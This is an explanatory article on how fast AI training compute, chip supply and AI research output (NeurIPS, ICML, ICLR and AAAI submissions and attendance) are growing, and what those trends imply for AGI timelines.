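# Growth in AI computing power and AI researchers, and what it implies for AI timelines

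## Growth rates, doubling times and the claim at issue

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some high level of ability, usually given as probabilities over future years rather than a single date. That level is most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Definitions vary between authors, and a looser one gives an earlier date for the same expected technical progress.

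Many short timelines start from the computing power and researchers' work that companies put into improving AI. Both have grown so fast that people routinely call the growth exponential. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, contains a full version of the argument. It argues that better AI requires exponentially growing investment and an exponentially growing research workforce, and that this growth can probably continue until around 2030. After that, it argues, progress will slow unless AI has become good enough to carry its own progress forward.

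The argument has four steps:

1. Computing power and research effort grow exponentially.
2. The growth will last.
3. It produces matching progress in what AI can do.
4. That progress brings AGI soon enough to change what people should do now.

None of these follows from the one before it. Steady growth can run into a shortage of chips or electricity. Even if chips stay plentiful, each further doubling can bring a smaller improvement. AI can become superhuman at mathematics and programming but stay poor at long, ill-defined work, which 80,000 Hours considers the strongest case against early AGI. And even if AGI is fifteen years away, that might not change what a government ought to do this year.

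The doubts also multiply. Suppose a reader gives each step an 80 percent chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The whole chain then has a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. (AGI might still come early by some other route, but this argument would not have shown it.)

### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

A modern AI model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters, and training sets their values. A computer feeds the network a piece of data, compares the output with the right answer, adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the output, and repeats this over trillions of pieces of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications). "Compute" on its own means all the computing power used for training, experiments and running finished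 models for customers.

Researchers can also improve a model without extra compute through algorithmic progress, which means finding methods that reach the same result with fewer operations or a better result with the same number. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gave an example in a 2025 survey of forecasters. If a later model uses twice the compute, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold.

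That survey's full definition of effective compute is based on how many times more compute a team would have needed to match the later model using the algorithms of the earlier date, with about three months to adapt to the larger scale. No single benchmark faithfully compares two models that are far apart in ability, so METR used a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value. An estimate of effective compute therefore depends on a judgement about quality, unlike a count of operations.

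In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) split effective compute into three factors: computing power per dollar, dollars spent, and the efficiency of algorithms. They multiply the three yearly growth factors and warn that the uncertainty compounds too. If each growth factor is 20 percent too high, the product is 73 percent too high.

### Three kinds of growth

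Linear growth adds the same amount every year: 100, 200, 300, 400. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year: 100, 200, 400, 800. In faster-than-exponential growth, the factor itself rises, as in 100, 200, 600, 2,400, where the quantity doubles, then triples, then quadruples.

Exponential and faster-than-exponential growth look much alike on an ordinary graph, since both rise steeply at the right-hand edge. They are easier to tell apart on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. On this scale, linear growth flattens, exponential growth follows a straight line, and faster-than-exponential growth curves upward. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price (1965) counted scientists and their papers, and relied on the fact that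 exponential growth in a count is linear growth in its logarithm.

Whether growth is exponential or hyperbolic matters for some AI forecasts. In exponential growth, a quantity *y* grows in proportion to its size, d*y*/d*t* = *ky*, so the percentage growth rate *k* is constant. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with the quantity. The simplest case is d*y*/d*t* = *ky*², whose solution, *y* = 1/(*k*(*T* − *t*)), becomes infinite at date *T*. Genewein and colleagues describe how AI that speeds up AI research could in principle produce such growth, but add that in finite natural systems frictions usually slow growth long before *T*. A few years of upward bend on a logarithmic chart are weak evidence of hyperbolic growth, because a single switch from one exponential rate to a steeper one looks the same.

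Exponential trends differ enormously among themselves, and doubling times make the differences easy to see. If a quantity multiplies by *g* in a year, it multiplies by *g* to the power *m*/12 in *m* months. Setting that equal to 2 and taking natural logarithms gives the conversion:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln(yearly factor)

The numerator, 12 × ln 2, is always 8.32. For a yearly growth factor of 5, ln 5 is 1.609, so the doubling time is 8.32 / 1.609, or 5.2 months. A factor of 2.5 gives 8.32 / 0.916, or about 9 months. Growth of 18 percent a year, a factor of 1.18, gives 8.32 / 0.166, or about 50 months.

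| Yearly factor | Doubling time | Powers of ten per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2 months | 0.70 | about 9.8 million times |
| 2.5 | about 9 months | 0.40 | about 9,500 times |
| 1.18 | about 4.2 years | 0.07 | about 5 times |

All three are exponential, so they appear as straight lines on a logarithmic chart, but a decade of growth at the slowest rate roughly equals a single year at the fastest. If we know only that AI's inputs grow exponentially, and not how fast, we can infer almost nothing about dates. We could also miss that one input is growing much faster than another.

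### Stocks, flows, inputs and results

A flow is an amount per period, such as the chips manufacturers sell in a quarter or the papers researchers publish in a year. A stock is an amount that has built up by a given time, such as all the chips in use or all the researcher-years so far (a researcher-year is one researcher working for one year). A flow and a stock of the same thing can grow at different rates.

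The headline figure for new computing power in *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, describes chips sold each quarter, not chips in use. The two can grow at different rates. Suppose a manufacturer sells 100 chips in its first year and multiplies sales by 2.5 every year after that. Its sales over four years are 100, 250, 625 and 1,563. If no chip wears out, the stock of chips in use is 100, 350, 975 and 2,538, which is growth by factors of 3.5, 2.8 and 2.6, gradually approaching 2.5. If sales then stay at 1,563 a year, the stock still rises by 62 percent the next year, so a slowdown in sales shows up late in the stock.

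Because stocks also lose members, a field can recruit heavily and still grow slowly. Price gave the example of a scientific literature that grows 7 percent a year, with a birth rate of perhaps 17 percent and a death rate of 10 percent. The death rate is this high because most new journals and authors soon stop publishing.

Another property of exponential flows is that the recent past outweighs everything earlier. Price made this famous in *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond* with the remark that 80 to 90 percent of all scientists who ever lived are alive now. If the number of new scientists doubles every 15 years, and a scientist lives another 45 years after entering the field, then three doublings fit into that span and seven-eighths of all scientists ever, 87.5 percent, are still alive. The same would have been true at any earlier date with the same growth rate and lifespans, so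 a large recent share is not evidence that the present is special.

Inputs also need to be distinguished from results. Compute, money and researchers' hours are inputs, while test scores, revenue and the length of the tasks that AI can complete are results. Papers are harder to classify because research produces them, but forecasters often use them as a proxy, an easily counted stand-in, for the effort that went into the research.

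Exponential growth in inputs does not guarantee exponential growth in capabilities. On Epoch AI's dashboard, training compute multiplies every year while an index of model capabilities rises by a roughly constant number of points. This is not necessarily disappointing, since the index has no natural zero and "twice as capable" has no clear meaning on it. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential inputs produce linear or exponential progress. Progress is linear if every equal gain in capability requires effective compute to multiply again, and exponential if capability rises in proportion to effective compute.

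### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

No input can grow exponentially for ever. Price pointed out in 1963 that another hundredfold rise in the number of scientists would mean two of them "for every man, woman, child, and dog" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*). Growth that meets a limit usually follows an S-shaped curve, which accelerates, passes a turning point, then levels off under a ceiling. The standard version is the logistic curve, d*y*/d*t* = *ky*(1 − *y*/*L*), where *L* is the ceiling. While *y* is small compared with *L*, the term in brackets is close to 1, so growth is nearly exponential.

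A ceiling has little effect on growth early on. For example, three quantities might start at 1, each with an initial growth rate that doubles it every year. One has no ceiling, one has a ceiling of a million, and one has a ceiling of a thousand. After five years they reach 32, 32 and 31, too close for someone whose measurements are off by 10 percent to tell them apart. After ten years they reach 1,024, 1,023 and 506, and the last has just passed its turning point.

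Curve-fitting software also struggles to predict where a logistic curve will level off. The simulation in *Trying to fit a logistic curve* generated 16 slightly noisy points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, then used a standard program to estimate that ceiling. The program found no answer when the points all came from well before the turning point, or when they ran right up to it. It produced estimates only when it had data from well beyond the turning point, and these ranged from 0.83 to 1.70.

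That experiment assumed the curve was logistic. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, showed that without this assumption even perfect data may be useless for predicting where growth ends. They constructed S-curves in which nothing slows growth until the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Up to that point growth is purely exponential, so even infinitely many exact measurements would not help predict the ceiling. They also found that fits to early data are biased towards placing the turning point close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. Their examples include decades of premature forecasts of peak oil production.

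A recent case from AI is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), which fitted an S-curve to time horizons that other researchers had read as exponential. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 50 percent. The fit put the turning point in June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared, which is where the known bias would put it. Ge and colleagues cautioned that data alone could not rule out either shape. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, nonetheless ranked the fit first among S-curves that forecasters had called too early, because the next model released departed from the flattening curve.

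Alexander recommends assuming that a trend nobody understands will last about as long again as it already has. By that rule, a seven-year-old trend has a 7 in 9 chance of lasting at least two more years. Growth in compute is better understood, because chip factories and power stations have known capacities and building times. Sandberg and colleagues recommend relying on this kind of outside knowledge more than on the shape of the curve so far.

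### From growth to dates and decisions

A timeline can be built from hazard rates, where the hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. With a constant hazard of 10 percent a year, the chance of AGI within five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, and within ten years it is 65 percent. If the hazard drops to 3 percent after the fifth year, the ten-year chance is 49 percent. These figures are invented, but 80,000 Hours argues for a similar pattern. It expects discovery to be most likely while compute and research labour are growing fastest, so the yearly chance of reaching AGI would fall substantially if AI able to contribute to AI research has not arrived by about 2028 to 2032. Growth in these inputs therefore affects the spread of a timeline as well as its middle.

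*Timelines to Transformative AI* treats the arrival date as critical to which threats people will face and which strategies are suitable. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say governments face an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. They consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically. A timeline helps with the dilemma only if the right action depends on whether the date is early or late. A funder who would pay for the same safety research in either case does not need to settle the date first.

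## Measurements of the computing power used for AI

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, published in May 2018, estimated the computing power used to train well-known AI systems, from AlexNet, an image classifier of 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program of 2017. It found that training compute had grown 300,000-fold, and other forecasters were still extrapolating from this measurement four years later. OpenAI first gave the doubling time as 3.5 months and later as 3.4. The original caption, preserved by AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasting, gives 3.43 months, so both figures are roundings of the same result. If training compute had doubled every 18 months, the usual shorthand for Moore's law of progress in computer chips, it would have grown only 12-fold over the same years.

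OpenAI measured compute per model rather than the world's total stock of chips because it thought compute per model was most likely to track how powerful the best models are. It attributed the growth mainly to researchers repeatedly finding ways to run more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows by a factor of about 11.5 a year. OpenAI thought this growth could continue for several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough.

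After AlphaGo Zero, the largest training runs almost stopped growing. GPT-3, the language model with the most training compute of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, according to a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov. At OpenAI's rate, compute would have grown more than 400 times in the two and a half years between them. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) attributed both the fast growth and the slowdown to small samples. They collected data on 123 systems, compared with OpenAI's 15, and saw two groups. Compute for ordinary systems doubled every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022. From late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, a few companies also trained systems using 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest, and compute for these doubled every 9.9 months. A trend line from ordinary systems to AlphaGo Zero makes growth look too fast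 because it includes the jump between the groups, while starting the line at AlphaGo Zero makes growth look too slow.

The boundary between the two groups is imprecise. Sevilla and colleagues picked the large systems by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold, and only 16 systems support the slower trend. In 2024 Epoch AI replaced the two groups with a simpler definition, which counts a model as frontier if it ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Frontier compute on this definition grew 5.3× a year from 2010 to May 2024, slowing to about 4.2× a year from around 2018. The 4.2× figure excludes AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, which used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers growth after 2018 to 3.3× a year.

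| Estimate | Models | Period | Doubling time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | large, well-known systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5 |
| Lyzhov | largest runs | 2018–2020 | over 2 years | under 1.4 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | ordinary systems | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | large-scale systems | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | ten largest at each date | 2018–2024 | 5.8 months | 4.2 |
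| Epoch AI, 2026 | frontier language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5 |

Epoch AI also checked its 2024 figure of 4× to 5× a year against the models that had set records for training compute. GPT-3, released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Growth of 4× a year from there gives 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2023, and growth of 5× gives 8 × 10²⁵. Google's Gemini Ultra, released that month, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁵. The match is good, but Epoch AI already knew the estimate for Gemini Ultra when it chose the rate. With only data from before GPT-3, it would have had to choose between 3.2× a year, the rate for all notable models, and 6.9×, the rate for frontier models. Those rates give anything from about 2 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for December 2023.

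### How to estimate the compute of a training run

Two of the methods behind these figures go back to the 2018 post. The first counts operations. Each piece of training data makes a forward pass through the network, which produces the output, and a backward pass, which works out the adjustments. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations, so the two together take three times the forward pass. The basic step is a multiplication followed by an addition, which makes two operations. So:

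training compute = 2 × 3 × (multiply-adds per example) × (examples processed)

For a language model, an example is a token, meaning a word or part of a word, and each active parameter is used in roughly one multiply-add per token. The formula then reduces to 6 × parameters × tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the training took about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

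The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a training run achieves. AlexNet's developers trained it for five to six days on two graphics chips, each with a peak of 1.58 × 10¹² operations a second. Assuming 33 percent utilisation, OpenAI estimated that the training took 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Counting AlexNet's operations directly gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 6 percent less.

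Estimates rarely agree so closely when information is missing. OpenAI aimed for accuracy within a factor of two or three, and some of its entries relied on bold guesses. For one translation system, the published training time was for a research model. The production version was trained on 100 to 1,000 times more data, but with one pass through the data instead of ten, which implies 10 to 100 times more compute. OpenAI multiplied the research model's compute by the geometric mean of that range, about 32.

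Many leading developers now publish neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it. Epoch AI often estimates the training compute of such models from their test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute it knows, and finds the compute that matches the new model's score. It then takes the median across tests. Epoch tested this method by hiding the known compute of several models in turn and estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure.

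If a company finds a better algorithm, its model scores higher, and an estimate of training compute based on test scores will be too high. For that reason, Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute this way. It also excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because their scores depend partly on compute used after training. Estimates made this way can't serve as independent evidence that compute raises test scores, because they assume it does.

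Other information, such as the cost of training, sometimes helps. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and from this Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which spans a factor of about nine. In a 2025 list of 33 models that probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI gave no number for eight, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

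Such errors can make a one-year growth rate useless, but they have much less effect on a rate measured over many years. If compute grows 5× a year and the estimate for the newest model is wrong by a factor of two, growth measured over the last year alone could come out as low as 2.5× or as high as 10×, while growth measured over six years would come out between 4.5× and 5.6× a year.

### Growth rates in November 2026

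On the dashboard that Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023, when buyers rushed for Nvidia's new H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The cost of frontier training runs rises 3.5× a year. Performance per dollar, the amount of computing power that a dollar spent on chips buys, has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. (An H100-equivalent is a unit of capacity that matches one H100, which performs up to 1,979 trillion low-precision operations a second.)

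The compute a developer can buy equals the dollars it spends multiplied by the compute each dollar buys, so the growth rates of spending and of compute per dollar should multiply to give the growth rate of training compute. Their product is 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2, close to the measured 5× per year. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in frontier training compute, and more compute per dollar accounts for the other quarter.

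The three rates agree as averages, but they cover different years and may not have agreed in any particular year. The price-performance series has only 12 quarters, from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, and Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent a year for the rate of improvement. Price-performance improved only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. At 6 percent a year, 5× growth in compute would have required spending to grow 4.7×.

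Growth in training compute can also be split into growth in the number of chips, the length of training runs, and the speed of each chip. For the largest models since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips grew 1.7× a year, the length of runs 1.5×, and the speed of each chip 1.4×. Longer runs therefore account for about a third of the growth. Multiplied together, the three rates give about 3.6× a year, less than the 4.2× Epoch AI measured for training compute in the same study, because each factor's data are missing for different models. For models with data on all three factors, the product grew 4.3× a year.

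Estimates of chip sales rest on firmer evidence than estimates of training runs, because companies have to publish accounts. Nvidia doesn't consistently break down its revenue by chip, so Epoch AI uses the company's comments to investors to estimate how much came from each type, then converts that revenue to chip numbers using estimated prices. Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after. Because Nvidia reports these totals, there is little doubt about the scale of the build-up, even though the chip numbers are estimates.

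### How training compute outgrows the supply of chips

Training compute can grow 5× a year for some years while the chip supply grows 2.5× a year, partly because training runs are getting longer, but it cannot do so for ever. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5× a year, because the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6× a year. If each year's runs also last 1.5 times as long as the previous year's, training compute grows about 3.8× a year. Epoch AI found that utilisation rose slightly too, by about 1.1× a year in the small set of models with data, which brings the growth in training compute to 4.2× a year. Run length will have to stop growing at some point.

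The other reason is that the leading developers began with a small share of the world's AI chips. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Because chips take time to install, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of 16 million H100s were in operation if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the computing power in operation, and Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory used perhaps another 15 percent. The rest probably went to cloud customers, smaller developers, and uses far from frontier research, such as choosing posts and advertisements for Meta's users.

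Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives figures for the total compute that each of five developers used at the end of 2025. The figures include compute for research, training and serving customers, regardless of who owned the chips.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
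| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI add up to about 3.5 million, which is 22 percent of 16 million or 30 percent of 12 million. The newer figures therefore support the May estimate. Adding Google's and Meta's AI laboratories brings the total to 6.1 million, which is 38 percent of 16 million or 51 percent of 12 million. Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI laboratories use, and the intervals for both are wide because it is uncertain how many of those chips each company gives its laboratory.

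OpenAI's figure is the most reliable because the company disclosed the electrical power of its data centres: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts power into a number of chips by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales half a quarter to two quarters earlier. The model includes a 10 percent chance that the disclosed power covers cooling and other overheads as well as computers. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, within 6 percent of the main estimate.

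The two methods agree less well about growth. OpenAI's compute grew 4.5× in 2025 when estimated from power (from about 384,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents), but 3.2× when estimated from spending (from 506,000 to 1.64 million). The evidence on Anthropic is even weaker, because its 2025 figure rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, its main competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic's cloud bill was only about 42 percent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it by renting Google's and Amazon's own chips.

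Even at the low end, OpenAI grew slightly faster than the world's stock of AI compute, which roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI considered a simple case in which the two leading companies hold 20 percent of the total and quadruple their compute each year, while the world triples its own. Their share then grows by a third annually, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching about 80 percent within five, after which the companies can grow little faster than chip production. The difference in growth rates seems to have persisted in 2026. In November, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, while the world's computing capacity had grown 2.6× in a year. Spending is an imperfect measure of capacity, though, because the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 percent in early 2026.

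A company's total compute can also grow at a different rate from its largest training run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used a larger share of its compute for research and development in 2024 than in 2025, when it divided its compute about evenly between research and development and serving its roughly one billion users. Its research compute therefore grew more slowly than its total. In 2024, most of the research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer can quickly enlarge its largest run by moving chips from experiments, or keep the run the same size for a year while its total compute quadruples.

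### Whether growth in compute is accelerating

Growth in training compute has sped up over seventy years. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled every 21 months from 1952 to 2010 and in less than 6 months afterwards. This was a single switch to a faster exponential rate. Growth today would be faster than exponential only if the rate were still rising.

Epoch AI tested this in 2024 by fitting several curves to the same data. It compared them using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better. For frontier models, an exponential with a slowdown in 2018 scored 201, a plain exponential scored 239, and a hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate keeps rising, scored 276. The hyperbolic curve did not beat the plain exponential in any of 1,000 random resamples of the data. Leaving out the two AlphaGo systems did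 not change the ranking.

The result is less clear for notable models, a broader set that includes much smaller systems. The hyperbolic curve scored only slightly worse than the exponential (1,355 against 1,352, where lower is better), and it scored better in 24 percent of resamples. Epoch AI concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration in the overall trend. However, growth had slowed at the frontier, which matters more for AGI forecasts.

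Growth estimates based on chip sales depend on the starting year. One analysis by Epoch AI found that Nvidia's stock of computing power grew 2.3× a year from 2019. Another, from January 2026, found that the stock from all major chip designers had grown 3.3× a year since 2022. The higher figure does not necessarily show an acceleration, because the second period begins just before a surge in 2023 that raises the average for any period that includes it. Sales have grown 2.5× a year since that surge. In November 2026, Epoch AI noted some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but these were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, called Rubin.

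The jump in performance per dollar that began in 2024 made up for a flat period before it. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016. That is an average increase of 49 percent a year over nine years.

Of the measures of AI computing power, the size of the largest data centre is the most likely to have accelerated. Epoch AI found that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3× a year, which is faster than the nine-month doubling time of leading supercomputers up to 2025. Colossus 1 held the record with 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Meta's Prometheus held it with 760,000 in May 2026. However, the trend covers only two years, and the plans announced so far point to slower growth. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January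 2028, which from today's 1.5 million would mean a doubling time of about 11 months. An unannounced site could still surpass Hyperion.

These series fit steady exponential growth, with jumps when companies adopted deep learning around 2010 and when they rushed to buy chips in 2023. None of them supports a forecast of continuing faster-than-exponential growth, which would need another argument, such as AI speeding up the design and production of chips.

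### How well the 5× trend holds for 2025 and 2026

All the estimates of training compute rely on runs whose size outsiders can work out, and there have been few of those lately. When Epoch AI compared OpenAI's growth with the training trend in May 2026, it acknowledged having "limited data for closed frontier models beyond early 2025". Epoch AI's online summary in September 2026 gives the 5× rate with a 90 percent interval of 4× to 6×. It lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A larger run may have been known by then, since parts of the summary were out of date, including its listing of a data centre that had lost its record months before.

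Taken at face value, the Grok 4 figure makes the trend of 5× a year look doubtful. Growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 was about 4.3× a year. If Grok 4 still held the record in September 2026, the average since GPT-3 would fall to about 3.2×. The previous record-holder, Grok-3, used an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, so the known record would have barely grown in 19 months, whereas at 5× a year it would have grown almost thirteenfold.

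The record for training compute also stood still after AlphaGo Zero, and the explanation may be the same. Grok-3 used far more compute than its contemporaries. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in the same month, used an estimated 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a seventh as much. When one developer jumps that far ahead, the record can stand for a year or two while other developers' training compute keeps growing at the usual pace.

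A real pause in the largest runs is also plausible. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, describes companies putting much of their compute into experiments to find better training methods before committing to a long, expensive run. Observers did not rate Grok 4 as much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, so other developers had little reason to copy its scale.

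AI companies had enough hardware to continue the growth in training compute since GPT-3. If that growth had continued at 4× to 5× a year, the largest run in September 2026 would have used between 2 × 10²⁷ and 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Colossus 2, at its November capacity, could supply about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. This estimate assumes 33 percent utilisation and the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, which runs at half the speed of the 8-bit operations used to define an H100-equivalent. But several companies share the site, and its capacity shows only what one of them could have trained.

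The 5× rate is therefore well supported from 2020 to early 2025, but mostly an extrapolation after that. Epoch AI's extrapolation implies around 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, which outsiders can check only if developers publish enough about their models. For 2026, the compute available to companies is easier to establish than the compute used in their largest training runs, because power contracts, cloud bills and buildings are harder to keep secret than training details.

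## Conference submissions and paper counts as a measure of AI research

Forecasters often count papers to measure research talent, because no company publishes figures on it the way Nvidia does on chip sales. AI researchers publish mostly at large yearly conferences rather than in journals. Authors submit a paper by a deadline, other researchers review it, and the organisers accept about a quarter of submissions. The leading machine-learning conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). AAAI, named after the association that runs it, covers AI more broadly.

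Forecasters most often cite figures from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*. Submissions to the conference's main track rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, or about 18 percent a year. At that rate, submissions double every 4.2 years, while training compute for frontier language models doubles about every five months.

### How the conference and the start year change the growth rate

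Starting the same series in 2017 makes growth look much faster. *Submission Tsunami at NeurIPS 2025*, a forum post by Joanne, gives 3,240 submissions for 2017 and calculates growth of 29 percent a year since then. That calculation uses a rough count of 25,000 for 2025. With the official count of 21,575, the rate is 27 percent. Submissions grew 43 percent a year from 2017 to 2020 and 18 percent a year after that.

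Submissions to ICML grew more steadily for a decade and then roughly doubled in a single year. The Wikipedia article *International Conference on Machine Learning* gives 1,037 submissions for 2015, and Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* gives 12,107 for 2025, an average increase of 28 percent a year. ICML (2026) reported 24,661 in its fact sheet for the next conference.

Submissions to AAAI also roughly doubled from 2025 to 2026, but the size of the increase depends on what counts as a submission. Paper Copilot's *AAAI 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,957 submissions for 2025. *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference*, by the programme chairs Jenkins and Taylor (2026), reports over 30,000 abstracts, which authors register in advance (more than 130 percent above the 2025 figure), and nearly 26,000 papers (about 100 percent above). *AI-Assisted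 Peer Review at Scale*, which describes AAAI's trial of AI-generated reviews, counts 22,977 papers that went to full review (77 percent above).

ICLR also decided on fewer papers than it received. ICLR 2026 received 19,525 valid submissions, but authors withdrew 5,042 and the organisers rejected 779 for breaking the rules, leaving roughly 13,700 for a decision. The 5,355 accepted papers were 27 percent of all submissions but 39 percent of those that got a decision.

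Sokolov and Kogan (2026) report in *NeurIPS 2026* that the conference accepted 7,896 main-track papers, up 49 percent from 5,290 the year before. If the organisers accepted the same share of submissions as in 2025, they received about 32,000, which would raise the growth rate since 2020 from 18 to 23 percent a year.

Attendance figures go back further. Sokolov and Kogan say around 600 scientists attended the first NeurIPS in 1987. The conference's 2025 fact sheet lists attendance for every year from 2010.

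| Year | NeurIPS attendance | ICML attendance |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,354 | |
| 2012 | 1,676 | |
| 2014 | 2,581 | |
| 2016 | 5,231 | |
| 2017 | 8,008 | 2,429 |
| 2018 | 8,648 | 5,019 |
| 2019 | 13,000 | 6,483 |
| 2020 (virtual) | 22,823 | 10,806 |
| 2021 (virtual) | 17,091 | 8,863 |
| 2022 | 15,390 | 7,103 |
| 2023 | 16,382 | 7,921 |
| 2024 | 19,756 | 9,095 |
| 2025 | about 26,400 | over 8,000 |
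| 2026 | about 35,000 | 22,789 |

Attendance depends heavily on where a conference meets and whether people have to travel. ICML attendance doubled between Sydney in 2017 and Stockholm in 2018. ICML and NeurIPS both drew record attendance when they went online in 2020, then shrank for two years. Recently, venue capacity has also limited attendance. ICML's 2026 meeting in Seoul sold out for the first time in the conference's history, so its in-person attendance of 20,456 reflects how many people the organisers could admit. NeurIPS (2026) split its conference between Sydney, Atlanta and Paris and guaranteed only one place per accepted paper, so the other co-authors had to register with the general public.

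From the same few conferences, a forecaster can get almost any growth rate between 3 and 104 percent a year:

| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS attendance | 2020–2025 | 3% |
| NeurIPS attendance | 1987–2026 | 11% |
| NeurIPS submissions | 2020–2025 | 18% |
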